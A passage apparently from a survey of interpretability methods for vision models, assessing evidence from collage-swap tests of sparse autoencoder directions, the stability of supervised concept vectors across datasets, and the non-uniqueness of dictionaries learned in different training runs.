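They tested what the directions do by subtracting $z_i d_i$ from an image's activations and measuring how its similarity to another image changed. The subtraction removes only the part that the autoencoder attributes to the feature, whereas a projection removes everything along the direction. In a test on pairs of four-picture collages, they swapped the features corresponding to the pictures that differed between the two collages. The median similarity after the swap was within 10% of the original, as expected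 if the features captured those pictures.

The collages used one picture for each of ten classes, so a direction for "cat" only had to represent one photograph of a cat, which is much easier than representing cats in general. The experiment is good evidence that subtracting a direction can remove a repeated piece of an image, but it only weakly supports the claim that sparse autoencoders recover categories.

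Supervised vectors are easier to reproduce if the examples stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of these vectors falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random negatives, and that concept activation regions stabilize in a broadly similar way. However, vectors fitted to ADE20k and Pascal differ greatly, so this stability does not carry over to a new probe dataset.

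Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data may learn different directions, which *Archetypal SAE* (2025) identifies as a problem for vision models. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the training objective does not determine which one a run finds. This matters most when someone interprets a single direction, since a feature for "wheel" in one run may be two features in the next. Training several autoencoders and matching each direction to its nearest counterpart in the other runs would show which directions recur, though a recurring direction may not have a clear meaning.
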